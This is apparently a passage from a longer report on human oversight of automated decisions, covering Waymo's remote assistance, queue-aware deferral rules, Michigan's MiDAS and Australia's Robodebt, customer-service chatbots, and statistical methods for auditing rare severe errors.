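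Waymo's main remedy was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for first responders. Fewer requests for help shorten the backlog, but more cars then cross dark intersections without a person confirming that it's safe. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can do this, although Waymo doesn't say how many happened without help.

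### Staffing for remote assistance

In February 2026, about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). A worker responds to a request from one car, usually within seconds, and then takes the next request from any car in the fleet. The workers don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. Waymo's account of the power cut doesn't include the number of workers on duty that night.

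Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, gave more detail in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote workers. Markey's office published the letter in a collection that opens with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). McNamara wrote that Waymo bases its staffing on the number of requests it expects in each city at each time of day. A car resolves the vast majority of its requests before a worker answers. Requests per mile have been falling, and Waymo expects to adjust its staffing as they fall further.

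Adding cars without adding helpers as the software improves may work on ordinary days, but it could make surges worse. Suppose better software halves the number of requests per car, and Waymo doubles its fleet without hiring more helpers. On an ordinary day, the helpers are as busy as before. But if half the fleet stops at once, twice as many cars need help as when half the old fleet stopped, and the last one waits twice as long. The number of helpers needed in a shared emergency depends on how many cars could need help at the same time, which grows with the fleet even if each car rarely needs help.

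*Remote Back Seat Operators*, written by Senator Edward J. Markey's staff and not by a Senate committee, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote workers intervene. Waymo called such figures trade secrets. The staff wanted them mainly to measure how autonomous the cars are, but the peak number of requests per helper would be more useful for judging whether another power cut could overwhelm the service.

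Much of the report concerns network delays, which were 150 milliseconds one way for Waymo's American workers and 250 for those in the Philippines. These delays matter much less than the queue, since a four-minute wait for a free worker is about a thousand times as long. The report doesn't discuss the power cut.

Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The companies had all assured the senator that their software would reject dangerous advice. Bainbridge's paper offers a possible reason for the worker's mistake. Plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who had to take over quickly could act only on minimal information. A remote worker who sees a street for a few seconds is in a similar position, so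 deferring to a person doesn't guarantee a good decision even when there is no queue.

Other companies describe different safeguards. Interiano, who handles government relations for the driverless truck company Aurora, writes that an unanswered request should not make a truck unsafe, because the truck would do something safe, such as pull off the freeway. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told the senator that it monitors how busy its helpers are and will add helpers, move requests to another centre or put fewer robotaxis in service. Reducing the fleet limits how many cars can get stuck, but only if the company does it before they stop.

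### Deferral rules that account for the queue

The deferral rule without capacity limits assumes that consulting a person always carries the same penalty. This assumption fails when people are busy, because each extra case delays others.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out a rule for a language model that can pass questions to a limited number of experts. The model's answer goes out unless

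*c*ₑ(1 − *h*) > *M*

where *h* is the chance that the answer is right, *c*ₑ is the cost of an error and *M* is the marginal cost of deferral. *M* includes the cost of the expert's review and all the extra waiting that one more case will cause, both now and later. As *M* rises, the model has to be less sure of its answer before deferral is worthwhile.

The ten-minute surge shows why a request's effect on later waiting matters. A request sent in the surge's first seconds gets an answer almost at once, but it takes up a helper's time, so the queue stays one request longer until the backlog clears 25 minutes later. The request therefore adds about 25 minutes of waiting, spread over other cars. Suppose an error is as bad as blocking a car for 100 minutes. On an ordinary day, when a request adds only the half minute it takes to answer, a car should ask for help if its chance of error is above 0.5%.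 At the start of the surge, it should ask only if the chance is above 25%. By the end of the ten minutes, the threshold falls to 15% because the backlog will clear sooner. A rule based only on the current queue would not raise the threshold at the start, when restraint would help most, because no queue has formed yet.

The system also has to learn how reliable the model is at each level of confidence, and it can learn this only from cases that experts have reviewed, so a few lucky results could make it stop deferring too early. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a cautious estimate, roughly the lowest accuracy that the reviews so far make plausible. The system defers more cases while evidence is scarce, but fewer when the queue is long. In their test on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts answered each question before the next arrived, but greatly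 improved overall performance when they were slower.

Three assumptions behind the rule limit what it could do in a power cut. The first is that experts always give the right answer, so the rule doesn't account for mistakes by tired or hurried people. The second is that all errors are equally serious. The third is that the mix of cases stays constant over time, but a power cut suddenly increases the number of doubtful cases and may also make the machine less accurate at a given level of confidence.

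The queue in their model has a maximum length. When it is full, the machine's least confident answers go out unchecked, so coverage rises to 100% during the worst of a surge. An operator can reduce this problem by giving each case its own error cost, so that a doubtful decision about a house fire stays in the queue while one about an umbrella goes out automatically. The operator can also let cases wait in a safe state, which is easy for a claim but harder for a car in traffic.

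Some offices have a limit on each person's workload instead of a shared queue. Saketos and colleagues describe work by Alves and colleagues from 2024 on this problem, in which the system estimates each expert's errors from past data and assigns cases to keep the total cost of errors low within everyone's limit. Suppose two clerks can each take one more claim, and these are the expected costs of their errors:

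| | Boat claim | Fire claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clerk A | $10 | $100 |
| Clerk B | $50 | $300 |

Clerk A is better at both the boat claim and the fire claim but has time for only one. Giving A the boat claim, where A's errors cost least, leaves the fire claim to B and costs $310 in total. Giving A the fire claim and B the boat claim costs $150. A system that ignored this limit and sent each claim to the best clerk would give both to A. The estimates need updating as coverage rises and the remaining cases get harder.

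## Customer service and public benefits

An overloaded reviewer may decide late or badly, but still sees the case. In the 2010s, two governments accused people on benefits of owing money, usually without an official looking at the evidence first. Michigan used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud in unemployment claims from 2013 to 2015. Australia used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments from 2015 to 2019.

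MiDAS and Robodebt applied fixed rules with no confidence threshold, so they processed cases that the rules fitted badly in the same way as cases that the rules fitted well. They therefore can't provide evidence on how errors are distributed along a confidence ranking, but they provide some evidence on the value of human checks.

### Michigan's fraud findings

According to Michigan Public (2015), MiDAS could flag a claim and issue a fraud finding with no human involvement. The state established more than 26,000 cases of unemployment fraud in 2014, over five times the yearly average. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. A claimant had 30 days to appeal, after which the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds without going to court.

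The state later reviewed all unappealed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

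(A higher figure of 93% for the computer's error rate, in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.)

If investigators had been as accurate on the first group as on the second, there would have been about 16,500 fewer false findings. This estimate probably overstates the benefit of using investigators, because the cases that reached them may have had stronger evidence. An error rate of 44% is also terrible for a process that can take people's wages.

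A second release, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain why the investigators did so badly. In the first 14,454 reviews of cases with some staff involvement, the agency reversed 6,872 determinations. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged the wages an employer reported for a whole quarter over the weeks in that quarter. Someone who worked for the first half of the quarter and claimed benefits for the second half would seem to have been working the whole time. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

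Without the reversals due to averaging, the reversal rate in this group would have been about 13%. Most of the errors that staff missed therefore came from a rule the agency itself adopted. An investigator who follows the same rule as the computer will usually reach the same wrong answer.

A reversal doesn't always mean the claimant had done nothing wrong. The agency reversed a finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often hard to get, so some of the reversed findings may have been right. Over the whole review, most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to commit fraud.

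So the computer was often right about the overpayment but wrong about intent, and intent determined how serious the error was. A person overpaid $1,000 by mistake owed $1,000, but a fraud finding raised the debt to $5,000 plus interest. Payroll records can show that a claim and a wage overlap but seldom show why, and the obvious way to find out is to ask the claimant. In 15% of the reversals in the second release, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new.

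MiDAS also lacked information the state already had. State records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* point to a major data-import fault that often led the system to accuse people without all the facts it needed.

Michigan set aside $20.8 million for refunds, but refunds couldn't undo all the harm. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that many people had their credit damaged and lost job opportunities and homes, and that more than a thousand filed for bankruptcy. The state stopped issuing fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015.

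### Robodebt

Australia had compared tax records with welfare records for years before Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes the overview by the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme. According to the overview, officials used to review about 20,000 files a year by hand, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after this process.

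Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about 14 times as many as officers would have reviewed in that time. The system asked recipients to explain each discrepancy online. If they didn't answer, or agreed with the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. The annual tax record shows $26,000. The system averages this over 26 fortnights to get $1,000 each, and treats the person as having hidden $1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. It then bills the person for whatever part of the benefit that income would have cancelled. The calculation is reliable only for people with steady pay, but benefits are largely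 meant for people without it. It was also unlawful, because the Social Security Act based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

The system treated a failure to respond as agreement. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Some of the rest had moved house since the debts arose, as much as five years earlier, and some didn't understand what they had to do. The system didn't warn those who did respond that confirming a correct annual total would lead to averaging. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

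That 76% isn't an error rate, because averaging can come close to the true debt for some people. The department couldn't have given an error rate, because it hadn't modelled how often the system would overstate debts, as it told the Commonwealth Ombudsman when asked, according to Computerworld's *Ombudsman*. Checking a modest random sample against employers' pay records would have exposed the problem.

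In one respect, Robodebt resembles an organisation automating its last cases. The old reviews had taken the strongest cases, and the Royal Commission thought those reviews had probably already found most of the money. The new scheme extended to much weaker cases and dropped the pay-record check at the same time, so nobody can say how much each change added to the errors.

Dropping the check also made each error more harmful. Under the old process, an officer usually spoke to the recipient before any debt existed. Under Robodebt, many people first heard of a wrong debt from a debt collector, and the department could add a 10% penalty without evidence that they had broken any rule. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, and quotes the Commission on people who took out loans or emptied their retirement savings to pay. News reports at the time described a young man's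 suicide.

As in Michigan, a person who only carries out the rule adds little protection. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff relied on the same tax data to raise debts when people didn't respond. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summarised the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". That is right about the old process, in which officers collected better evidence.

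The outside checks failed too, partly for reasons that better software would not have fixed. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled another department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

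The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019 and later reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Companies that use language models to answer customers usually automate part of the work and keep staff for the rest. The best-known example is Klarna, a Swedish payments company, which announced in 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and satisfied customers as well as human agents did, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%.

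In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). The company began hiring freelance agents again and promised that customers could always speak to a person.

The share of automated chats didn't fall after Klarna's announcement, though many people took it as a retreat from automation. Klarna had reversed only its plan to do without people for the remaining chats. It told Big Technology after the announcement that the assistant still covered two thirds of chats and did the work of 100 more agents than the year before. The assistant had also taken on harder questions, such as why Klarna had refused someone a service. By late 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853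 employees* (2025). In November 2026 it announced a personal assistant for WhatsApp and iMessage, separate from its customer service, so it is still expanding its use of AI.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it no longer needed 45 customer service roles because a voice bot it had introduced to sort incoming calls had cut calls by 2,000 a week. In August it kept the roles and called its assessment an error. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank had to concede that calls had risen. Managers had resorted to overtime and put team leaders on the phones.

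The bank's case was weak even on its own figures. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 for each of the 45 roles, or nine per working day. Unless those calls were very long, losing them would not have left 45 people without work. According to ITPro, the bank wanted the bot to take simple requests so that staff could deal with complicated ones. If it succeeded, staff would have been left with the slow calls, like the insurer's last 500 claims.

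The bank has continued to automate and cut jobs since the reversal. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reports that the bank is extending an AI agent that directs customers to the right kind of support. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) projects that it will have cut 1,000 jobs by the end of 2026. Some of the cuts at Australian banks come from moving work abroad, so that number doesn't measure how many jobs AI has replaced. A parliamentary committee called in the heads of the country's four largest banks in November 2026 to explain the cuts.

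### Contacts that end without an agent

Companies often judge a chatbot by its containment rate, the share of contacts that end without a human agent. Some call these contacts "resolved". Suppose 1,000 customers contact the insurer's chatbot, with these invented results:

| What happened | Customers | Ended without an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot gave a right answer | 520 | yes |
| The chatbot gave a wrong answer and the customer accepted it | 70 | yes |
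| The customer gave up | 80 | yes |
| The customer reached a person | 330 | no |

The containment rate is 67%, but the chatbot helped only 52% of the customers, so 22% of the contacts counted as successes did not help the customer. The insurer could raise the rate by making the service worse. If it hid its telephone number and 100 of the 330 customers who wanted a person gave up, containment would rise to 77% without any more right answers. Robodebt's designers also deliberately left a telephone number, that of the compliance division, out of their letters to force people to respond online.

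Repeat inquiries are a better measure, because some customers who get a bad answer come back. But the measure misses errors that customers can't recognise, and these can be expensive. A customer who is wrongly told that a policy doesn't cover a burst pipe may believe it and pay the plumber. A percentage fall in repeat inquiries is also hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a 25% fall could mean a drop from 4% of contacts to 3%, or from 40% to 30%.

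Satisfaction scores have much the same weakness, since a customer can be pleased with a quick, polite answer that is wrong. Comparing the chatbot's scores with those of human agents is also unfair to the agents if they get the harder conversations.

Michigan's review is unusually good evidence that many decisions can be wrong without drawing a complaint. Claimants resolved 4,955 fraud cases through appeals, about 7% of the total. The state then checked the other 93%, which a containment rate would have counted as successes, and reversed about 70% of them. Chatbots are surely wrong less often, but small errors in customer service probably go unchallenged even more easily, because someone asking about a late refund has much less reason to object than someone facing a fivefold bill.

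### Where high coverage held up

Among these cases, Klarna comes closest to success at high coverage. It kept two thirds of its chats automated for more than a year and continued to report good figures for satisfaction and repeat inquiries, though neither is an error rate. The figures were identical to those from the first month, so Klarna may have been repeating its launch figures instead of measuring again.

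The Spanish breast screening study is stronger evidence at about the same coverage, because cancer detection rose there even though some cancers may have been missed in the unread examinations. Unlike the outcome of a chat that ends without a complaint, cancer detection can be measured whether or not the patient complains.

In a sense, MiDAS had similar coverage. It made 64% of Michigan's unappealed fraud findings on its own, and the state reversed 85% of those. The share of cases automated therefore explains very little of the difference. A Klarna customer starts the conversation, can supply missing details and can ask for a person, and most mistakes about a payment are easy to correct. The Spanish software left the suspicious examinations to two radiologists. MiDAS made accusations of fraud, its most damaging kind of decision, without the claimant's explanation, which was the evidence that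 could best have settled the question.

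## Estimating rare severe errors

At 80% coverage, the insurer's staff decide 2,000 claims. If the machine also records what it would have decided on these claims, and the most experienced staff establish the right answers, the insurer can count 420 machine errors. Nobody checks the other 8,000 claims, so on this evidence the machine could have got all of them right or all of them wrong, and its error rate over all 10,000 claims could be anything from 4.2% to 84.2%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives ranges of this kind and distinguishes them from confidence intervals, which allow only for chance in drawing a sample.

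A manager's reasonable guess that the true figure is near the bottom of the range depends on the confidence score working as well on the unseen claims as on the seen ones. The score doesn't work that well when the system makes an error with high confidence.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often can't solve the general problem, in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) recovers a single figure only under two assumptions. Among cases with the same recorded features, the choice of which to check must be unrelated to the right answer, and every kind of case must have some chance of being checked. A confidence threshold violates the second assumption because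 claims above it are never checked. Random checks satisfy both by design, but relying on complaints does not, as Michigan found when it reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) adds random checks to deferral. An expert reviews every case below the threshold and a random share γ of the cases above it. If γ is 10%, each error found in a random check counts as ten. The method adjusts the threshold as errors turn up, so that the share of errors escaping review approaches a target. That share differs from the target by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/*n*, where η sets the size of the adjustments and *n* is the expected number of errors.

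With η and γ both at 0.1, the limit for *n* errors is 20/*n*. For 500 errors that is 4 percentage points, but for five severe errors it is 400 points, which guarantees nothing. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that their main guarantee may be weak when errors are rare. Their two safety tests used data with error rates of 21% and 30%, so the results provide little evidence about severe errors that happen once in thousands of cases.

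### The rule of three

Suppose the insurer checks *n* automated claims at random and finds no severe errors. If the true rate of severe errors is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n*·ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean checks, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean checks. If the insurer handles 10,000 claims a year, that means checking every automated claim for nearly four years.

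The result is an upper limit, not an estimate. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. If none of the 1,500 patients in a trial develops liver failure, the limit is 1 in 500, even if the drug never harms the liver.

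A single severe error raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the insurer would then need 47,000 checks to bring it below 1 in 10,000. A machine that meets the required rate can easily fail the test. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, 30,000 checks will find no severe errors only 22% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, they will find none 74% of the time.

The rule also assumes that the checkers notice every severe error. Radiologists missed 30% of cancers when cancer was rare in their caseload. If the insurer's checkers missed the same share of severe errors, the insurer would need about 43,000 checks instead of 30,000.

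### Miles needed to show that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, written for the research institute RAND. They took their benchmarks from American roads in 2013.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles with no failure, to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
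| Miles to measure such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All figures use 95% confidence, and the last row also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement in a car that really is 20% better. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Measuring any rate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events, so a safer car takes longer to measure because those events happen less often. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove before release, through test driving alone, that their cars caused fewer deaths.

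Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are now well past the distances needed for injuries and crashes, but far short of the billions needed for deaths. A larger improvement takes fewer miles to show, but the formula behind the last row then becomes unreliable. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for the 11 billion miles, because the improved cars would still have about 99 deaths over that distance.

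The formula's error matters more for a car that cuts deaths by 80%. The formula gives only 177 million miles, but even driving that far without a death would fail the 275-million-mile test. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, a little over twice Waymo's total.

Kalra and Paddock treat the car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the mileage adds to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose they see a 90% chance that the car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate and a 10% chance that it is double. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that the rate is double falls to 1.4%. If they had started at even odds, it would still be 11%. The mileage helps in both cases, but the final confidence depends heavily on the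 starting estimate, which the mileage can't justify, and the post says that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### Checking some claims more often than others

The insurer can find severe errors sooner by checking more of the claims where it expects them. Suppose it can check 400 of its 8,000 automated claims, and suspects that most severe errors are in the 400 claims about injuries or damaged houses. A simple random sample would include about 20 of those claims. If there were 12 severe errors, all among the injury and house claims, the sample would miss all 12 more than half the time.

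Instead, the insurer divides the claims into two strata, or groups, and samples each separately:

| | Suspected high harm | Other claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated claims | 400 | 7,600 |
| Claims checked | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of a check | 1 in 2 | 1 in 38 |
| Severe errors found | 6 | 0 |
| Estimated severe errors | 12 | 0 |
| 95% upper limit | 20 | about 114 |

Each error is weighted by one divided by its chance of being checked, so an error in the first column stands for two and an error in the second for 38. Without this weighting, the insurer would report a severe-error rate of 1.5% (6 in 400) instead of 0.15% (12 in 8,000). In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, add-ons with bundled scripts made up 11.5% of the collection but 40% of the sample. Reweighting for this and for the add-ons' source lowered the estimated share that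 had flaws from 38.7% to 27.3%.

Suppose one of the 200 other claims does contain a severe error. The claimant reported a small leak and the machine denied the claim with high confidence, but the leak had made the house unsafe. The estimated total rises from 12 to 50, and the upper limit for the other claims from about 114 to 180. One more error among the suspected claims would have added only two to the estimate.

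The usual measure of uncertainty gives no warning of this. Choi and colleagues give the variance of a stratified estimate as

Σ *W*ⱼ² · (1 − *n*ⱼ/*N*ⱼ) · *S*ⱼ²/*n*ⱼ

where *W*ⱼ is the stratum's share of all cases, *N*ⱼ its size, *n*ⱼ the number checked and *S*ⱼ² the variance of the results within it. If the insurer estimates *S*ⱼ² from a stratum where it found no errors, it gets zero, as though it knew that stratum perfectly. In the example, the standard error of the total is 3.4 claims before the leak turns up and 38 afterwards. For a stratum with no errors found, the rule of three is a safer guide.

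How to divide the checks depends on what the insurer wants to know. Choi and colleagues estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on a large set of test questions from only 200 labels, using strata based on stated confidence. A simple random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 percentage points. Dividing the labels in proportion to the strata's sizes reduced the error to 2.46 points, but giving every stratum the same number raised it to 4.56 because large strata received too few labels.

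When the strata's variances are known, the estimate is most precise if each stratum gets checks in proportion to *N*ⱼ*S*ⱼ, its size times its standard deviation. An insurer estimating total harm would use the variance of harm, which directs more checks to large claims. But it has to guess those variances first, and a stratum wrongly thought harmless might get no checks. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) guards against this by reserving part of the sample for plain random selection. Very small selection chances still cause problems because they produce large weights, as *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) notes. Its experiments use a version of the estimate that accepts a slight bias to reduce variance.

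Another approach is to run a small audit first and use its results to place the remaining checks. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) tried this on LinkedIn records that a Qwen model had labelled. Based on the first 350 checks, an estimated 91% of the bias in the final analysis came from records the model should have flagged but hadn't, so the next checks went to unflagged records. But a small first audit can mislead. In a simulation where such misses caused 12% of the bias, an audit of 400 checks found only four misses and gave an estimate of 45%. With 1,500 checks, the estimate was 21%.

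### Elusion tests

Lawyers face a similar problem when they search millions of documents for those they must hand to the other side. Software ranks the documents, and people read only the most promising ones. An elusion test estimates the share of unread documents that are relevant by checking a random sample of them. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 is enough to estimate that share to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, and the field became somewhat fixated on that number.

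The advertised margin of error of two percentage points for a random sample of 2,400 documents amounts to 80,000 documents in a collection of 4 million. Lawyers also care more about recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found, and *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that samples of this size estimate recall with a margin several times larger. If 1% of the collection is relevant, the sample contains only about 24 relevant documents. A recall estimate of 75% based on those 24 has a margin of about 17 points either way.

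An elusion test also can't detect mistakes by the people who read the other documents. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from the e-discovery association ACEDS, gives an invented example with 5 million documents.

| | Marked relevant by people | Marked irrelevant by people | Unread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
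| Truly relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The elusion test uses only the last column and assumes the reviewers' decisions are correct, which gives a recall of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three groups gives a recall of 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

The article's author works for a firm that supports such searches and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But real cases show the same gap. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) covers reviews for Irish litigation, and ACEDS reports five instances in which the elusion method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave compared two reviews of 45,004 documents from an opioid archive. *Gen AI TAR* (Cameron) reports that a generative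 AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents, while a 24-person team using older ranking software found 64%. According to ACEDS, an elusion test had put the team's recall at 100% because the sample of unread documents contained no relevant ones. The reviewers had seen the relevant documents they missed but had marked them irrelevant.

An insurer that audits only its automated claims would make the same mistake. It would learn how often the system makes errors on claims that no clerk reviews, but not how often clerks wrongly refuse the claims the system sends them.

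### Labels needed to choose a confidence score

Audits can also help an insurer choose between two confidence scores, but this takes far more labels than most people would expect. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) asked how many labeled cases it takes to be certain which of several selective predictors has the lowest AUGRC, the area measure that gives more weight to confident errors.

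If two models give the same answer to a case, its label can't affect which of them is more accurate. It can still affect which has the better AUGRC, because one model may have ranked that answer first and the other last. Kuboyama ran 108 comparisons on nine datasets. Labelling only the cases on which the models disagreed was always enough to determine the most accurate model, but never enough to determine which had the best AUGRC. Even someone who knew in advance which labels would be most useful would have needed 56% to 57% of the labels on average to find the best AUGRC. In 96 of the 108 comparisons, 20% of the labels was certain to be too few.

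For ten image classifiers, choosing the best of three confidence scores required 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels. Accepting any score within 0.0005 of the best reduced the range to 50%–67%. That tolerance equals about five errors at the very top of the ranking.

These figures apply when the comparison must be certain for one fixed set of cases, whatever the unread labels turn out to be. A random sample could show which score is probably better with far fewer labels, especially if the difference is large. AUGRC also ignores severity, so the comparison is even harder for an insurer that cares about a few very costly errors.

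### Kinds of case nobody has seen

An audit can only measure errors on the kinds of claim it contains. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next case will be of a kind not yet seen:

chance of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

To see why, we can compare each observation with the rest of the records. Its kind is missing from the rest only if that kind was seen exactly once. So if the insurer sorts 1,000 randomly chosen claims into kinds and 30 kinds appear once, 30 of the claims are of a kind not found among the other 999. The chance that the next claim is of a new kind is therefore about 3%.

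The estimate can distinguish Koopman's two imaginary cases, in each of which testing turns up 1,000 surprises. With 100,000 kinds of surprise, about 990 kinds appear exactly once, so about 99% of future surprises will be new. With 100 kinds, almost certainly none appears just once, so the estimate is zero. (Zero is still only an estimate, just as a clean audit doesn't prove that errors never happen.)

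The method assumes that observations are independent draws from a fixed mix, an assumption that fails when a new product such as a home battery appears. Someone also has to decide what counts as a kind, since "construction zone" could be one kind or thousands. The estimate gives only the chance of meeting something new, not how the machine would handle it or how much harm would follow.

*Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) is more optimistic about legal documents. Its models and two sets of data indicate that the documents a search misses are unlikely to contain topics absent from those it finds, even at moderate recall. If a search has a 75% chance of finding each relevant document, independently of the others, it will miss all five documents on a topic about once in a thousand times. But it will miss a topic with a single document a quarter of the time. And if the software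 fails to recognise a topic, the chances are not independent, since it may miss all five documents for the same reason.

### Extrapolating from large errors

When an insurer has records of some costly errors but none of the catastrophic ones it fears, it can try to extrapolate. Engineers do this to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold *u* follow a standard curve:

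P(loss > *u* + *y*, given loss > *u*) ≈ (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail shrinks. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ).

The result depends heavily on ξ. Suppose *u* and σ are both $10,000, and the insurer wants to know what share of errors above $10,000 will cost more than $100,000. The share is about 1 in 8,000 if ξ is 0, and 1 in 30 if ξ is 0.5. With data on fifty errors above $10,000, the insurer could typically estimate a ξ of 0.5 only to within about 0.4, so it could not tell whether the tail was fairly mild or very dangerous.

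The method assumes that losses are independent, that they come from the same distribution, and that the threshold is high enough for the curve to fit. It also assumes that errors more severe than any yet observed follow the same pattern as the large errors in the data. In driving, researchers might use how closely cars pass pedestrians to estimate how often cars hit them. This could work if most collisions are near misses that went slightly worse. It would fail for a car that brakes well for everyone it detects but occasionally doesn't detect someone, because its record of near misses would make it look safer than it is.

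### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases. For a loss *L* and a worst fraction *q*, the general formula is

CVaR = minimum over *t* of { *t* + E[max(*L* − *t*, 0)] / *q* }

The best *t* is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction. The formula adds the average excess over *t*, and it is correct even when several claims tie at that loss.

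For the worst 1% of the insurer's automated claims, it is easier to sort the claims by loss and average the top 1%. At full coverage this means the worst 100 claims, at 95% the worst 95 and at 80% the worst 80. The three cost patterns from the claims example give these results:

| Cost of an error in the first, middle and last band | CVaR at 80% coverage | At 95% | At 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
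| $100, $300, $1,000 | $100 | $300 | $1,000 |
| $300, $300, $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| $2,000, $300, $100 | $2,000 | $1,732 | $1,660 |

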